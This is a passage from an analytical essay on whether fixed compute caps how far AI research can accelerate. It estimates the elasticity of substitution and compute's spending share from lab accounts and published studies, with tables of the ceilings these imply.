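| σ | ρ | Ceiling with fixed compute | Ceiling with a fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 | 64 |
| 1 | 0 | none | none |

A ceiling of 2 appears in both columns, one row apart, so the same ceiling corresponds to two different elasticities. Anyone who quotes Amdahl's law for AI research therefore has to say which version they mean.

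Economists use both versions. Jones and Tonetti leave the tasks that AI doesn't perform unchanged, so their formula belongs in the fixed-compute column. If AI performed 95% of tasks with infinite productivity, output would rise by a factor of 20 at σ = 0.5, as in Amdahl's law, but by a factor of only 3.6 at their preferred σ of 0.3. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, instead holds the research budget fixed. In his model, machines, including AI, do some research tasks and people do the rest. As the machines become infinitely productive at their tasks, the speedup approaches s^(−1/(1−σ)), where s is now the share of spending that goes to human labor. If that share is a half and σ is 0.5, the limit is 4.

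A second METR note from 2026, in which Kwa estimates how much coding agents speed up individual researchers, applies the fixed-budget formula to a researcher's time. If coding takes up half the time before AI and becomes g times faster per hour, the researcher's output rises by

[0.5 × g^(σ−1) + 0.5]^(1/(σ−1))

At σ = 0 this can't exceed 2, and neither can the amount of code, because code is only useful together with the other work. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa concludes that, under the model's assumptions, coding and other research work can't be strict complements. One assumption is that each line of new code is as valuable as a line of old code, and Kwa lists wordier code and barely useful code as reasons for doubt. The result also isn't direct evidence about compute, since both activities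 in the formula are a researcher's work.

The fixed-budget formula suits a researcher's week, because time saved on coding can go to other work. It suits chips less well. One laboratory may be able to spend its savings on more chips, but if every laboratory tries this while supply is fixed, the price rises and they get no more chips in total. For the industry as a whole, the fixed-compute ceiling therefore applies until factories produce more chips.

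The thought experiment with unlimited labor, however, ignores the chips that run the AI researchers. A real company divides its chips between running those researchers and running experiments. If better algorithms let each AI researcher run on ever fewer chips, the company can gradually move the freed chips to experiments. When 70% of the chips already go to experiments, this raises the ceiling by a factor of at most 1.43.

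## How much does the ceiling depend on compute's share, and what is that share?

The ceiling on the speedup is s^(1/ρ), where s is compute's current share. When ρ is close to zero, even a modest change in s changes the ceiling enormously. Most of the debate has nevertheless been about ρ, and Forethought calls the share parameter "less important" and sets it to 0.5.

Taking the logarithm of the ceiling shows how the two parameters combine:

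ln(ceiling) = ln(1/s) / |ρ|

If compute's share s rises by 1%, for example from 0.50 to 0.505, the ceiling falls by about 1/|ρ| percent. That is 1% at ρ = −1, 2.5% at ρ = −0.4, 5% at ρ = −0.2 and 10% at ρ = −0.1. A rise of one percentage point, from 0.50 to 0.51, is twice as large, and at ρ = −0.2 it lowers the ceiling from 32 to 29.

Nobody knows s to within a percentage point. The table shows the ceiling for three values that are all easy to defend.

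| ρ | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 | Highest ceiling divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.3 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| −0.4 | 20 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 8.3 |
| −0.2 | 411 | 32 | 6 | 69 |
| −0.1 | 169,000 | 1,024 | 35 | 4,800 |

Compute's share, s, matters most where complementarity is weak. At ρ = −1, even a large error in s leaves the ceiling on the speedup between 1.4 and 3.3, so fixed compute keeps research from accelerating much either way. At ρ = −0.2, the same error can change the ceiling from sixfold to about 400-fold.

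Compute's share, s, matters less than ρ in one respect, because only ρ determines whether there is a ceiling at all. Davidson reports published estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15. Moving across that range changes the logarithm of the ceiling by a factor of 8, while moving s from 0.7 to 0.3 changes it by a factor of 3.4. But Davidson's own best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the ceiling rises without limit as ρ approaches 0, but its lowest value, at ρ = −0.2, depends on s and is 6 if s is 0.7 or 411 if s is 0.3.

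The share also matters when someone infers ρ from a ceiling they find believable. Davidson does this when he equates a ceiling of 10 with ρ = −0.3, which is correct only if s = 0.5. If s = 0.7, a ceiling of 10 corresponds to ρ = −0.15, and if s = 0.3, to ρ = −0.52.

Early in an acceleration, s matters more than ρ. With ten times today's labor and s = 0.5, changing ρ from −0.2 to 0 raises the speedup only from 2.8 to 3.2. Keeping ρ at −0.2 and changing s from 0.7 to 0.3 raises it from 1.8 to 4.5. This is because the first 1% of extra labor adds (1−s)% to research effort whatever the value of ρ, and ρ starts to matter only once labor has grown far more than compute. The next table shows speedups at ρ = −0.2 with compute fixed.

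| Cognitive labor (today = 1) | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 15 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 85 | 15 | 4.3 |
| Unlimited | 411 | 32 | 6 |

### Davidson's reason for choosing 0.5

Davidson defended the value of 0.5 in the comments on his Forethought note, after Greenblatt asked what the model assumed about its starting point. Laboratories pay top researchers very high salaries, which suggests that another good researcher is worth a lot to them. Researchers also want more compute, which suggests that additional chips are worth a lot too. Davidson concluded that neither input alone is holding research back, and that equal shares are roughly right, though probably not exactly.

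This argument rules out a share very close to 0 or 1. If s were 0.02, doubling the chips would speed up research by little more than 1%, and researchers would hardly bother to ask for them. But a laboratory would want more of both inputs whether the share was 0.3 or 0.7, and at ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 69 times higher for a share of 0.3 than for 0.7.

High salaries are also ambiguous evidence. One commenter objected that they weren't that high, and that companies hire famous researchers partly to impress investors, who can't judge talent for themselves. They also pointed out that a small lead over competitors can be very profitable, so a company may pay a lot for a researcher who speeds up its work only slightly. One researcher's salary doesn't determine labor's share, which also depends on how many researchers there are and how much the laboratory spends on chips.

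### Estimating the share from spending

A laboratory that wants the most research for its money will shift spending between chips and staff until the last dollar adds the same amount of research in either use. Suppose that it then spends $60 million on research compute and $40 million on staff. An extra 1% of compute costs $600,000 and an extra 1% of labor costs $400,000, so the compute adds 1.5 times as much research as the labor does. In the CES function the two effects must add up to 1%, which makes them 0.6% and 0.4%. Compute's share s is therefore 0.6, the same as its share of spending:

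s = rK / (rK + wL)

Here r is the price of a unit of compute and w is the price of a unit of labor. The elasticity of substitution doesn't appear in the formula, so someone could calculate s from a laboratory's accounts without knowing ρ. The formula assumes that the laboratory minimizes its costs and can buy any amount of each input at a fixed price.

Discussing the article he wrote with Wu, Whitfill cited figures from the news site The Information showing that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. These figures give a compute share of s = 0.59, and a ceiling of 14 at ρ = −0.2.

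Both amounts may be too low. The $1 billion is an amortized figure, meaning OpenAI spread the cost over several years. Epoch AI guesses that it used two years, in which case the company spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. OpenAI spent another $3 billion on what it called training compute, and outsiders don't know where it drew the line between training and research. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of the combined $5 billion. If research includes everything else, it came to about $4.5 billion. All of these numbers are based on investor documents from September 2024, so they include projections for the end of that year.

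Salaries leave out the company stock that employees receive. Whitfill and Wu assume elsewhere that salaries make up 40% of total pay, which would turn $700 million into $1.75 billion. According to Zitron (2026), *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, the company's audited accounts show research and development expenses of $7.81 billion for 2024. Subtracting $5 billion for compute leaves about $2.8 billion for research staff and everything else, which suggests an upper limit on research staff's total pay.

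The table combines these amounts and gives the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 for each combination.

| OpenAI's labor costs in 2024 | Research compute: $1 billion | Research compute: $2 billion | Research compute: $4.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7 billion (salaries) | s = 0.59, ceiling 14 | s = 0.74, ceiling 4.5 | s = 0.87, ceiling 2.1 |
| $1.75 billion (with an allowance for shares) | s = 0.36, ceiling 157 | s = 0.53, ceiling 23 | s = 0.72, ceiling 5.2 |
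| $2.8 billion (all R&D costs except compute) | s = 0.26, ceiling 790 | s = 0.42, ceiling 80 | s = 0.62, ceiling 11 |

For a single company in a single year, with ρ held constant, the ceiling could be anything from 2 to 790. The two extremes are the least believable, because each combines a broad definition of one input with a narrow definition of the other. Broad definitions of both put compute's share between 0.62 and 0.72, but they count the whole $4.5 billion as spending on experiments, when experiments were only part of it.

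OpenAI's accounts for 2025 give slightly more direct evidence. Zitron reports research and development expenses of $19.18 billion, of which OpenAI paid $10.59 billion to Microsoft, probably to train models. If the payments to Microsoft were all for compute and the rest was for labor, compute's share was 0.55. The share would be higher if OpenAI also rented compute from other suppliers, and lower if the final training runs were excluded.

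Two smaller companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, have published better data because they had to disclose their costs when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI's totals from these filings include stock compensation. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of that year. Compute's share is therefore 0.75 at MiniMax and 0.72 at Z.ai. Removing the percentages that Denain and Wu attribute to final training runs lowers both shares to about 0.7, which implies a ceiling of about 6 at ρ = −0.2. The staff costs appear to include employees who do no research, so the true shares may be somewhat higher.

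Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025 and $2.9 billion on staff and other costs combined. The estimate is based on press reports of Anthropic's own "optimistic" projections, and Epoch AI calls it somewhat speculative. If the whole $2.9 billion paid for research labor, compute's share was 0.59. Excluding final training runs lowers the share to between 0.52 and 0.56, if those runs used the same fraction of compute as they did at the other three companies. Part of the $2.9 billion must have paid for things other than research labor, which again would make the share higher.

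Company accounts may also overstate compute's share by recording the chips that run AI researchers as R&D compute, when they count as a labor cost here. This problem will get worse as AI does more of the research. If $1 billion of Anthropic's $4.1 billion in R&D compute spending had gone to running coding agents for its own researchers, moving it to the labor side would lower compute's share, s, from 0.59 to 0.44. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling would rise from 14 to 59.

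Old accounts can mislead as well, because s changes when compute and labor grow at different rates. Kwa says compute is tripling every year. At ρ = −0.2, tripling compute while labor stays fixed lowers s from 0.5 to 0.45, so the speedup still available from unlimited labor rises from 32-fold to 57-fold. If coding agents also tripled cognitive labor over that year, s would stay at 0.5. Accounts from 2024 therefore give the ceiling for a laboratory that received unlimited labor in 2024, and that ceiling may have changed since.

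### Guesses about output

Spending reveals s only indirectly. It is also possible to ask people who know AI research how much more of it a laboratory would do with more chips or more staff. Greenblatt gave his answer in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, as part of an estimate of how much AI assistance speeds up progress:

pace of algorithmic progress = (speed of employees)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

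Compute's exponent is its share, so s = 0.45 and the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 is 54. But Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents, and finds it somewhat plausible that labor's is 0.7 and compute's is 0.3, or the other way round. The ceiling would be 411 at s = 0.3 and 6 at s = 0.7.

This function is Cobb-Douglas, so by itself it implies no ceiling. Greenblatt thinks AI research is closer to Cobb-Douglas than to a CES function with a clearly negative ρ, and he trusts his formula only while the inputs grow less than 30-fold. We can still get s for a CES function from his exponents, because s describes only the effect of small changes from today's inputs. The ceiling of 54 comes from combining his exponent with Davidson's example value of ρ, and Greenblatt doesn't endorse it.

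The choice of exponents also greatly affects near-term estimates. If AI made employees four times as fast and compute stayed fixed, algorithmic progress would be 2.1 times as fast with Greenblatt's preferred exponents, and 2.6 or 1.5 times as fast with his two alternatives. Kwa calculates from the preferred exponents that employees would have to be 3.52 times as fast to double the pace of research. They would have to be 2.7 times as fast if labor's exponent were 0.7, and 10 times as fast if it were 0.3.

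Anthropic appears to assume a higher share for compute, though the evidence is indirect. Redwood Research quotes the company's system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity uplift it had observed. Its employees reported a fourfold uplift, so a doubling would take about a 40-fold uplift. Greenblatt calculates that it would take only a 5.3-fold uplift. He assumes that two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from larger training runs, so overall progress doubles when algorithmic progress becomes 2.5 times as fast.

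Under those assumptions, Anthropic's figure requires a labor exponent of about 0.25, or s = 0.75. In a CES function with ρ = −0.2, where extra labor helps less and less, s = 0.68 would be enough. Greenblatt is very skeptical of the figure. He also suspects that the survey mostly captured a general impression, in which case neither "fourfold" nor "40-fold" has a clear meaning. An s derived from the figure is therefore weak evidence.

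A commenter on Whitfill and Wu's article arrived at a much lower share, guessing that Anthropic would produce 1.5 times as much research with twice the researchers and 1.18 times as much with twice the GPUs. As exponents, these are 0.58 for labor and 0.24 for compute, because 2^0.58 ≈ 1.5 and 2^0.24 ≈ 1.18. They add up to 0.82 instead of 1 because doubling both inputs would multiply output by only 1.77. Dividing compute's exponent by the total gives s = 0.29, which implies a ceiling on research effort of about 490 at ρ = −0.2.

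The missing 0.18 could reflect the difficulty of doing more research in parallel. Whitfill and Wu's equation for progress allows for this by raising research effort to a power of at most 1. With a power of 0.82, 490 times today's research effort would make algorithms improve only about 160 times as fast.

This guess isn't quite comparable with Greenblatt's, because it is about the number of researchers, while his is about their speed. Redwood Research points out that multiplying a company's number of staff is much less useful than multiplying everyone's speed by the same factor. If the commenter had considered faster researchers instead of more of them, labor's exponent would presumably have been higher and s even lower than 0.29.

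### Why spending and output could disagree

The same commenter also guessed that Anthropic spends 0.28 times as much on wages as on research compute. That gives s = 1/1.28 = 0.78 and a ceiling of 3.4, compared with 490 from the commenter's other guess about the company.

The earlier example of a laboratory with 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips illustrates the conflict. If the guess about output applies, one more researcher adds as much research as 245 more chips. If the guess about spending applies too, a researcher costs only as much as 28 chips. The laboratory could then give up 28 chips, hire one person and gain almost nine times as much research as it lost. It should keep making such trades until it no longer gains from them. Either something prevents laboratories from doing this, or at least one of the guesses is wrong. The commenter thought the spending method's assumptions were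 probably wrong.

Stock compensation is one likely reason. The commenter noted that employees of AI companies receive most of their pay in stock, which is worth hundreds of times as much as in 2017. Counting only salaries therefore understates the cost of labor and overstates compute's share. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the MiniMax and Z.ai figures include stock compensation and still put compute's share at about 0.7.

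Hiring a researcher also costs more than the wages. New researchers need training and supervision, which take experienced colleagues' time, and a company that is growing quickly can absorb only a limited number at once. If these adjustment costs doubled the price of an additional researcher, the $700 million that OpenAI spent on salaries would count as $1.4 billion. With $1 billion of research compute, s would then be 0.42 instead of 0.59, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would be 80 instead of 14. In reply to the commenter, Whitfill agreed that adjustment costs could matter, perhaps mainly from 2021 to 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic were hiring fast.

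Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, has enough market power to charge well above its costs. That markup alone doesn't distort the measure, because a laboratory compares what a chip adds with its full price, including Nvidia's profit. The measure is distorted when the price depends on the quantity bought. With a bulk discount, the next chip costs less than the average one, so total spending overstates how much an additional chip is worth to the laboratory. If the next chip cost a quarter less than average, OpenAI's compute share would be 0.52 rather than 0.59.

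A chip shortage has the opposite effect, because a laboratory that can't get all the chips it wants at the going price values an additional chip at more than that price, so its spending understates s. Partnerships can also distort the share, in either direction, if the company doesn't pay a market price for compute. The commenter mentions Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic as a case where this may have happened.

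Companies also buy chips for reasons other than current research. Since the release of ChatGPT, compute has brought in revenue directly, and a company may stockpile chips now to use once AI systems can do the research. If it counts these chips under research, compute's measured share is too high.

Finally, laboratories may divide their budgets badly. Another commenter on the Forethought note suspects that they spend too little on labor for historical and cultural reasons, since much progress comes from running many experiments efficiently and improving existing ideas, and more people could do that work. Hiring famous researchers to impress investors would instead mean spending too much on labor, because part of their pay buys no research.

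Most of these distortions make the spending-based share too high, though chip shortages and prestige hires are the main exceptions. The true share could therefore plausibly be somewhat below the 0.5 to 0.75 that the broader accounts suggest, and closer to Greenblatt's 0.45. But the lower figures rest on two people's intuitions, and Greenblatt's own range extends up to 0.7. Without better evidence, any value from 0.3 to 0.7 seems defensible, and Davidson's 0.5 is a reasonable midpoint with a large margin of error.

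A laboratory could narrow the range by giving some of its research teams, chosen at random, 20% more compute for a few months and comparing their results with those of the other teams. The extra compute should raise their output by about 6% if s is 0.3 and by about 14% if s is 0.7. Research output is hard to score and varies a lot from team to team, so it would take many teams to tell 6% from 14%. The effect of a larger increase in compute would be easier to detect, but it would also depend on ρ, so it would not measure s alone.

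## What ceilings follow from estimated elasticities?

A laboratory's spending in a single year is some evidence of compute's share, s, but not of the elasticity of substitution, σ. To estimate σ, economists have to see how the mix of inputs changes when relative prices change. Few AI companies have existed long enough to provide such data, so the debate began with an estimate from manufacturing.

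### The 0.7 from US manufacturing

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett used the elasticity of substitution in Epoch AI's case against a software-only acceleration. They knew of no good estimate for AI research itself, but noted that labor and capital are complements in many industries and cited an elasticity of 0.7 for US manufacturing. They thought even this much complementarity would end the acceleration before software became ten times as efficient.

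Davidson wasn't sure where the factor of ten came from, so he reconstructed the argument in the Forethought note. He rounded the ρ implied by σ = 0.7 to −0.4 and got a maximum speed of about 6 times today's. Without the rounding, the ceiling is 5.0 times today's speed with equal shares.

Epoch AI has other evidence. Among several software fields, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that compute matters but, as Epoch AI acknowledges, doesn't show that labor can't replace compute. Programming libraries and coding tools have also automated much of a researcher's work without causing an explosion, but that is evidence about how well one research task replaces another, not how well labor replaces experiments. The argument for a low ceiling therefore depends mostly on the estimate of 0.7.

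The figure comes from Oberfield and Raval's working paper, *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2014). The published version (2021) gives a revised range of 0.5 to 0.7. Their data come from the US Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants every five years. Wages differ between local labor markets, while machines cost roughly the same everywhere, so plants in high-wage areas have a reason to use more machines per worker. Oberfield and Raval use the size of this response to infer an elasticity of about 0.3 to 0.5 for an individual plant.

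The elasticity for the whole sector is higher because customers also respond. When wages rise, plants with many machines gain a cost advantage and take business from plants with many workers. In its simplest form, their formula is

σ for the sector = (1−χ) × σ for a plant + χ × ε

Here χ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much plants differ in their use of capital, and ε measures how readily business moves between plants when costs change. In 1987 the average plant elasticity was 0.43, χ averaged about 0.1 within industries and ε was about 2.9. These numbers give an industry elasticity of 0.68, which matches the average that Oberfield and Raval report. For manufacturing as a whole, they estimate 0.72 in 1987 and 0.54 in 2007.

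It is unclear which of these estimates applies to an AI laboratory. If all its projects need similar amounts of compute, the laboratory resembles a single plant, and an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.5 gives a ceiling of 1.3 to 2 with equal shares. If it can move researchers from projects that need a lot of compute to projects that need a lot of thought, it resembles the whole sector. AI projects may also differ from one another more than factories do. With the other 1987 numbers unchanged, a χ of 0.23 would be enough to raise σ to 1 and remove the ceiling, but nobody has measured χ for AI research.

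Forethought makes a similar point without the formula. There may be several routes to better AI, such as extrapolating from small experiments, designing better experiments, or building better software around existing models. A company with abundant labor would choose the route that compute limits least.

Oberfield and Raval also define the sector's elasticity only for small changes from existing prices, and they don't assume that the sector as a whole has a CES production function. The ceiling of 5 comes from assuming that σ stays at 0.7 however abundant labor becomes, which their data don't show even for manufacturing.

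### The range of economic estimates

Davidson had heard of estimates of ρ from −1.2 to −0.15. These correspond to σ between 0.45 and 0.87 and, with equal shares, to ceilings between 1.8 and 102. The table gives his ceilings for α = 0.5 next to published elasticities of similar size. Most of the published elasticities come from the literature review in Oberfield and Raval.

| ρ | σ | Ceiling | A similar published estimate |
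|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | Low end of Oberfield and Raval's range for US manufacturing |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | Average US manufacturing industry in 1987 (0.68) |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | Whole US economy, 2015 study by Herrendorf and others (0.84) |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | High end of the range Davidson had heard |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | High end of two studies of US data from 2004 and 2007 (0.9) |
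| 0 | 1 | none | US data, 1976 study by Berndt (about 1) |

The same review lists estimates above 1, which imply no ceiling. Karabarbounis and Neiman found 1.25 by comparing countries, and Thomas Piketty found 1.3 to 1.6. Estimates from economics can therefore support a ceiling of 2, a ceiling of 1,000 or no ceiling, depending on the study.

One reason for the disagreement is that prices and technology change at the same time. If machines become cheaper and firms use more of them, the firms may be responding to the price, or new technology may have made machines more useful. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that data on output, inputs and their marginal products over time can't separate the two explanations without further assumptions. Oberfield and Raval avoid the problem by comparing plants in different places in the same year. A similar comparison is hard to make for AI companies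 because there are so few of them.

### Why factories may be a poor guide

Davidson thinks σ is higher in AI research than in these studies, partly because most of them measure short-run responses. This objection is weaker against the estimate that Epoch AI used, which comes from Oberfield and Raval. They argue that it measures a plant's long-run response, because local wage differences in the US last a long time (the correlation between 1990 and 2000 was 0.93).

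Their other results partly support Davidson. When they follow the same plants over time, the elasticity is 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. In their model, if a change in wages leads inventors to develop different machines, the elasticity lies between their main estimate and 1. More time would raise the ceiling but, in that model, never remove it. The increase could be large, since the ceiling is 2.8 at σ = 0.6 and 512 at σ = 0.9.

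Davidson's objection that such studies cover more workers, but not smarter or faster ones, applies to Oberfield and Raval. They measure labor by what plants spend on wages and adjust local wages for education and experience, so a highly skilled worker counts as more labor than an unskilled one. This is a sensible way to keep skill differences from distorting the estimate, but it means the estimate can't show whether a plant with cleverer workers would need fewer machines.

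The remaining difference is that an AI laboratory wants only knowledge, which it may be able to get in several ways, while a washing machine factory has to deliver the machines themselves. According to Forethought, the factory would gain much less than the laboratory from optimizing every step, and it has no equivalent of running an experiment at a smaller scale.

These are reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research, but they don't establish how much higher. Davidson chose his range for ρ, −0.2 to 0, partly because he finds a ceiling below about 30 hard to believe. The alternative is to estimate σ directly from data on AI companies.

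### The first estimate from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu did this in 2025 with data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. Their regressions use 27 observations, each for one company in one year, but the years they list add up to only 25.

Like the estimates of s from spending, their method assumes that each company chooses the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the amount of research it wants. With a CES function, this gives

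ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. If the logarithm of compute per employee is plotted against the logarithm of relative wages, the slope is σ. Whitfill and Wu give each company its own constant, so the estimate depends on how each company changed over time and not on differences between companies.

All of the data involve some guesswork:

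- **Staff.** The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include people who do no research.
- **Wages.** Financial statements cover DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For other years and companies, Whitfill and Wu used job postings, salary websites and news reports.
- **Price of compute.** They used rental prices for the chips that each company was probably using that year, converted into dollars per computation.
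- **Research compute.** They had no direct data. They added up Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute for each company's notable models and divided by three, because OpenAI's spending on research and training compute reportedly had a ratio of 1 to 3 in 2024.

Whitfill and Wu call research compute their coarsest variable. If the ratio of one third were wrong by the same factor every year, the error would only change the constant, but the estimate is biased if the ratio changed over time along with relative prices. Such a change seems likely because AI companies changed a great deal between 2014 and 2024. One commenter calculated that the method implies about $30 million of research compute for OpenAI in 2024, when the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion.

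With research compute measured this way, σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that elasticity, if the price of compute halves relative to wages, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee. Labor and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1, so this estimate implies no ceiling on how much additional labor can speed up research with fixed compute.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that a company can run, which is x times the ratio of research compute to training compute, where x again stands for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. Since the cost of each experiment now depends on training compute, the regression includes training compute as an additional variable. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but zero,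 the Leontief case, is well within the margin of error.

These standard errors leave out mistakes in the underlying data. When Whitfill and Wu allow for them, the standard error of the near-frontier estimate rises to 0.42. Two standard errors above −0.10 is about 0.7, so even this estimate is compatible with the figure from manufacturing and a ceiling of 5.

### Why the two estimates differ

Both estimates start from the fact that AI companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. That implies compute is a substitute for labor if its price was falling, and a complement if its price was rising. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, but near-frontier experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than computation got cheaper.

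Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company keeps the same staff at the same wages while the price of compute falls to a quarter. It increases its research compute 32-fold, and its largest training run also grows 32-fold. If we measure raw compute, the quantity rose 32-fold as the price fell fourfold, so σ is 2.5. If we count near-frontier experiments instead, each one costs eight times as much (32 divided by 4), but the company still runs as many as before. It didn't replace any of them with labor, so σ is 0.

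Whitfill and Wu write that the data for raw compute are better. But they argue that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed drastically. For this reason, they leaned toward the near-frontier version in the original article, though they admitted that the argument is far from airtight. If both versions are wrong, adding a variable can make the estimate worse.

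The near-frontier version has a more serious problem. Research compute in these data is always a third of training compute, so training compute appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out, leaving only a comparison between relative wages and headcount. The estimate of −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, a company employed about 0.1% more people when relative wages were 1% higher. The estimate therefore contains no information about how many experiments anyone ran. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong, because their data in effect hold the number of near-frontier experiments constant.

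A constant number of experiments is also hard to reconcile with σ = 0. A company in that position would gain nothing from hiring more researchers. Yet *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports Whitfill and Wu's estimate that headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic doubled or tripled every year from 2022 to 2024. Some of the new employees worked on products, but surely not all of them.

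Davidson also argues that near-frontier experiments aren't the limiting input. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If these experiments were the bottleneck, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, and it didn't. They could still be the bottleneck if researchers got better at extrapolating from small runs, so that x rose as the number of large runs fell. But then x isn't fixed, and better AI researchers might raise it further.

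The table shows how Whitfill and Wu's estimates change with different data and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data and method | Observations | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
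| Using local wages to isolate price changes | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| With a different price of compute | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

For the years since 2020, which are the most relevant to today's laboratories, the raw-compute estimate is less than one standard error above 1. The row with local wages is meant to address the problem that Diamond and his coauthors identified. New technology may have made compute more useful to researchers just as it was getting cheaper. If so, the 2.58 overstates how strongly companies responded to price. Wages in the surrounding area should affect what a company pays without affecting its technology. But with only four companies, there are few areas to compare, and wages and technology may both have risen steadily over the period.

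### A correction for better algorithms

The last row of that table is the only one in which raw compute gives an elasticity below 1. It comes from the online discussion of the article, where Davidson pointed out that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, so the effective price of compute falls faster than the price of chips. Whitfill and Wu agreed. When they assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. The near-frontier estimate hardly changed, because algorithmic efficiency cancels out of the ratio of research compute to training compute.

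For raw compute, the main estimate of 2.58 implies no ceiling and the new estimate of 0.89 implies one, although the paper describes the new estimates as qualitatively similar to the main ones. With equal shares, the ceiling is about 270 at σ = 0.89, 14 at one standard error lower (0.79), and about 10^30 at one standard error higher (0.99). At two standard errors higher, there is no ceiling.

A standard error of 0.10 isn't unusually large for this kind of study, but it makes the ceiling very uncertain because the ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. The table shows how an error of 0.1 in either direction changes the ceiling at different elasticities, with s = 0.5.

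| Estimated σ | Ceiling if σ is 0.1 lower | Ceiling at the estimate | Ceiling if σ is 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 5.0 | 16 |
| 0.8 | 5.0 | 16 | 512 |
| 0.89 | 14 | 270 | about 10^30 |

To know the ceiling to within a factor of two at σ = 0.89, researchers would need to estimate σ with a standard error of about 0.012. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, as it usually does, that would take roughly 70 times as much data, or about 1,900 company-years. They would also need to know compute's share, s. At σ = 0.89, the ceiling is 18 if s is 0.7 and 17,000 if s is 0.3.

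With equal shares and only 100 times today's labor, the same uncertainty matters much less, since the speedup is 5.1 times at σ = 0.79 and 9.7 times at σ = 0.99.

The 0.89 may also be too low. If better algorithms let each chip do more, they lower the effective price of compute and raise its effective quantity by the same factor. With A for algorithmic efficiency, the equation should be

ln(AK/L) = σ × ln(wA/r) + constant

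The equation that Whitfill and Wu posted in the discussion adjusts the price of compute for algorithmic efficiency (A), but not the quantity. If they ran the regression that way, a rough calculation with A in both gives σ ≈ 1.5, which implies no ceiling. Their two estimates, 2.58 and 0.89, are what one would get if compute per employee grew 4.1-fold a year, relative wages grew 1.73-fold and algorithmic efficiency grew 2.83-fold (the same as doubling every eight months). At those rates, effective compute per employee would have grown 11.6-fold a year, and wages relative to the effective price of compute 4.9-fold.

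There is a simpler reason to expect an estimate above 1. Changing the units of compute doesn't change how much a company spends on it. If compute's share of spending grows while its effective price falls, companies are buying more than enough extra compute to offset the lower price, which happens only if σ is above 1. Faster algorithmic progress makes the effective price fall faster, but it can't turn substitutes into complements. The main case for complements in these data is therefore still the near-frontier version, despite its problems.

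### Estimates since 2025

No later study appears to have produced a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the 2025 findings as inconclusive. They add that it is still unclear whether the need for experimental compute grows as training runs get larger. The estimates of 2.58 and −0.10 differ on this question.

Researchers who need an elasticity for their models still borrow one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) takes a value of 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth. With equal shares, an elasticity of 0.61 between labor and research compute would imply a ceiling of about 3. But σ in that paper describes how well one research task replaces another, when either people or AI systems can do the tasks. The paper leaves out the separate role of compute for experiments, so its value isn't an estimate of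 the elasticity between labor and research compute.

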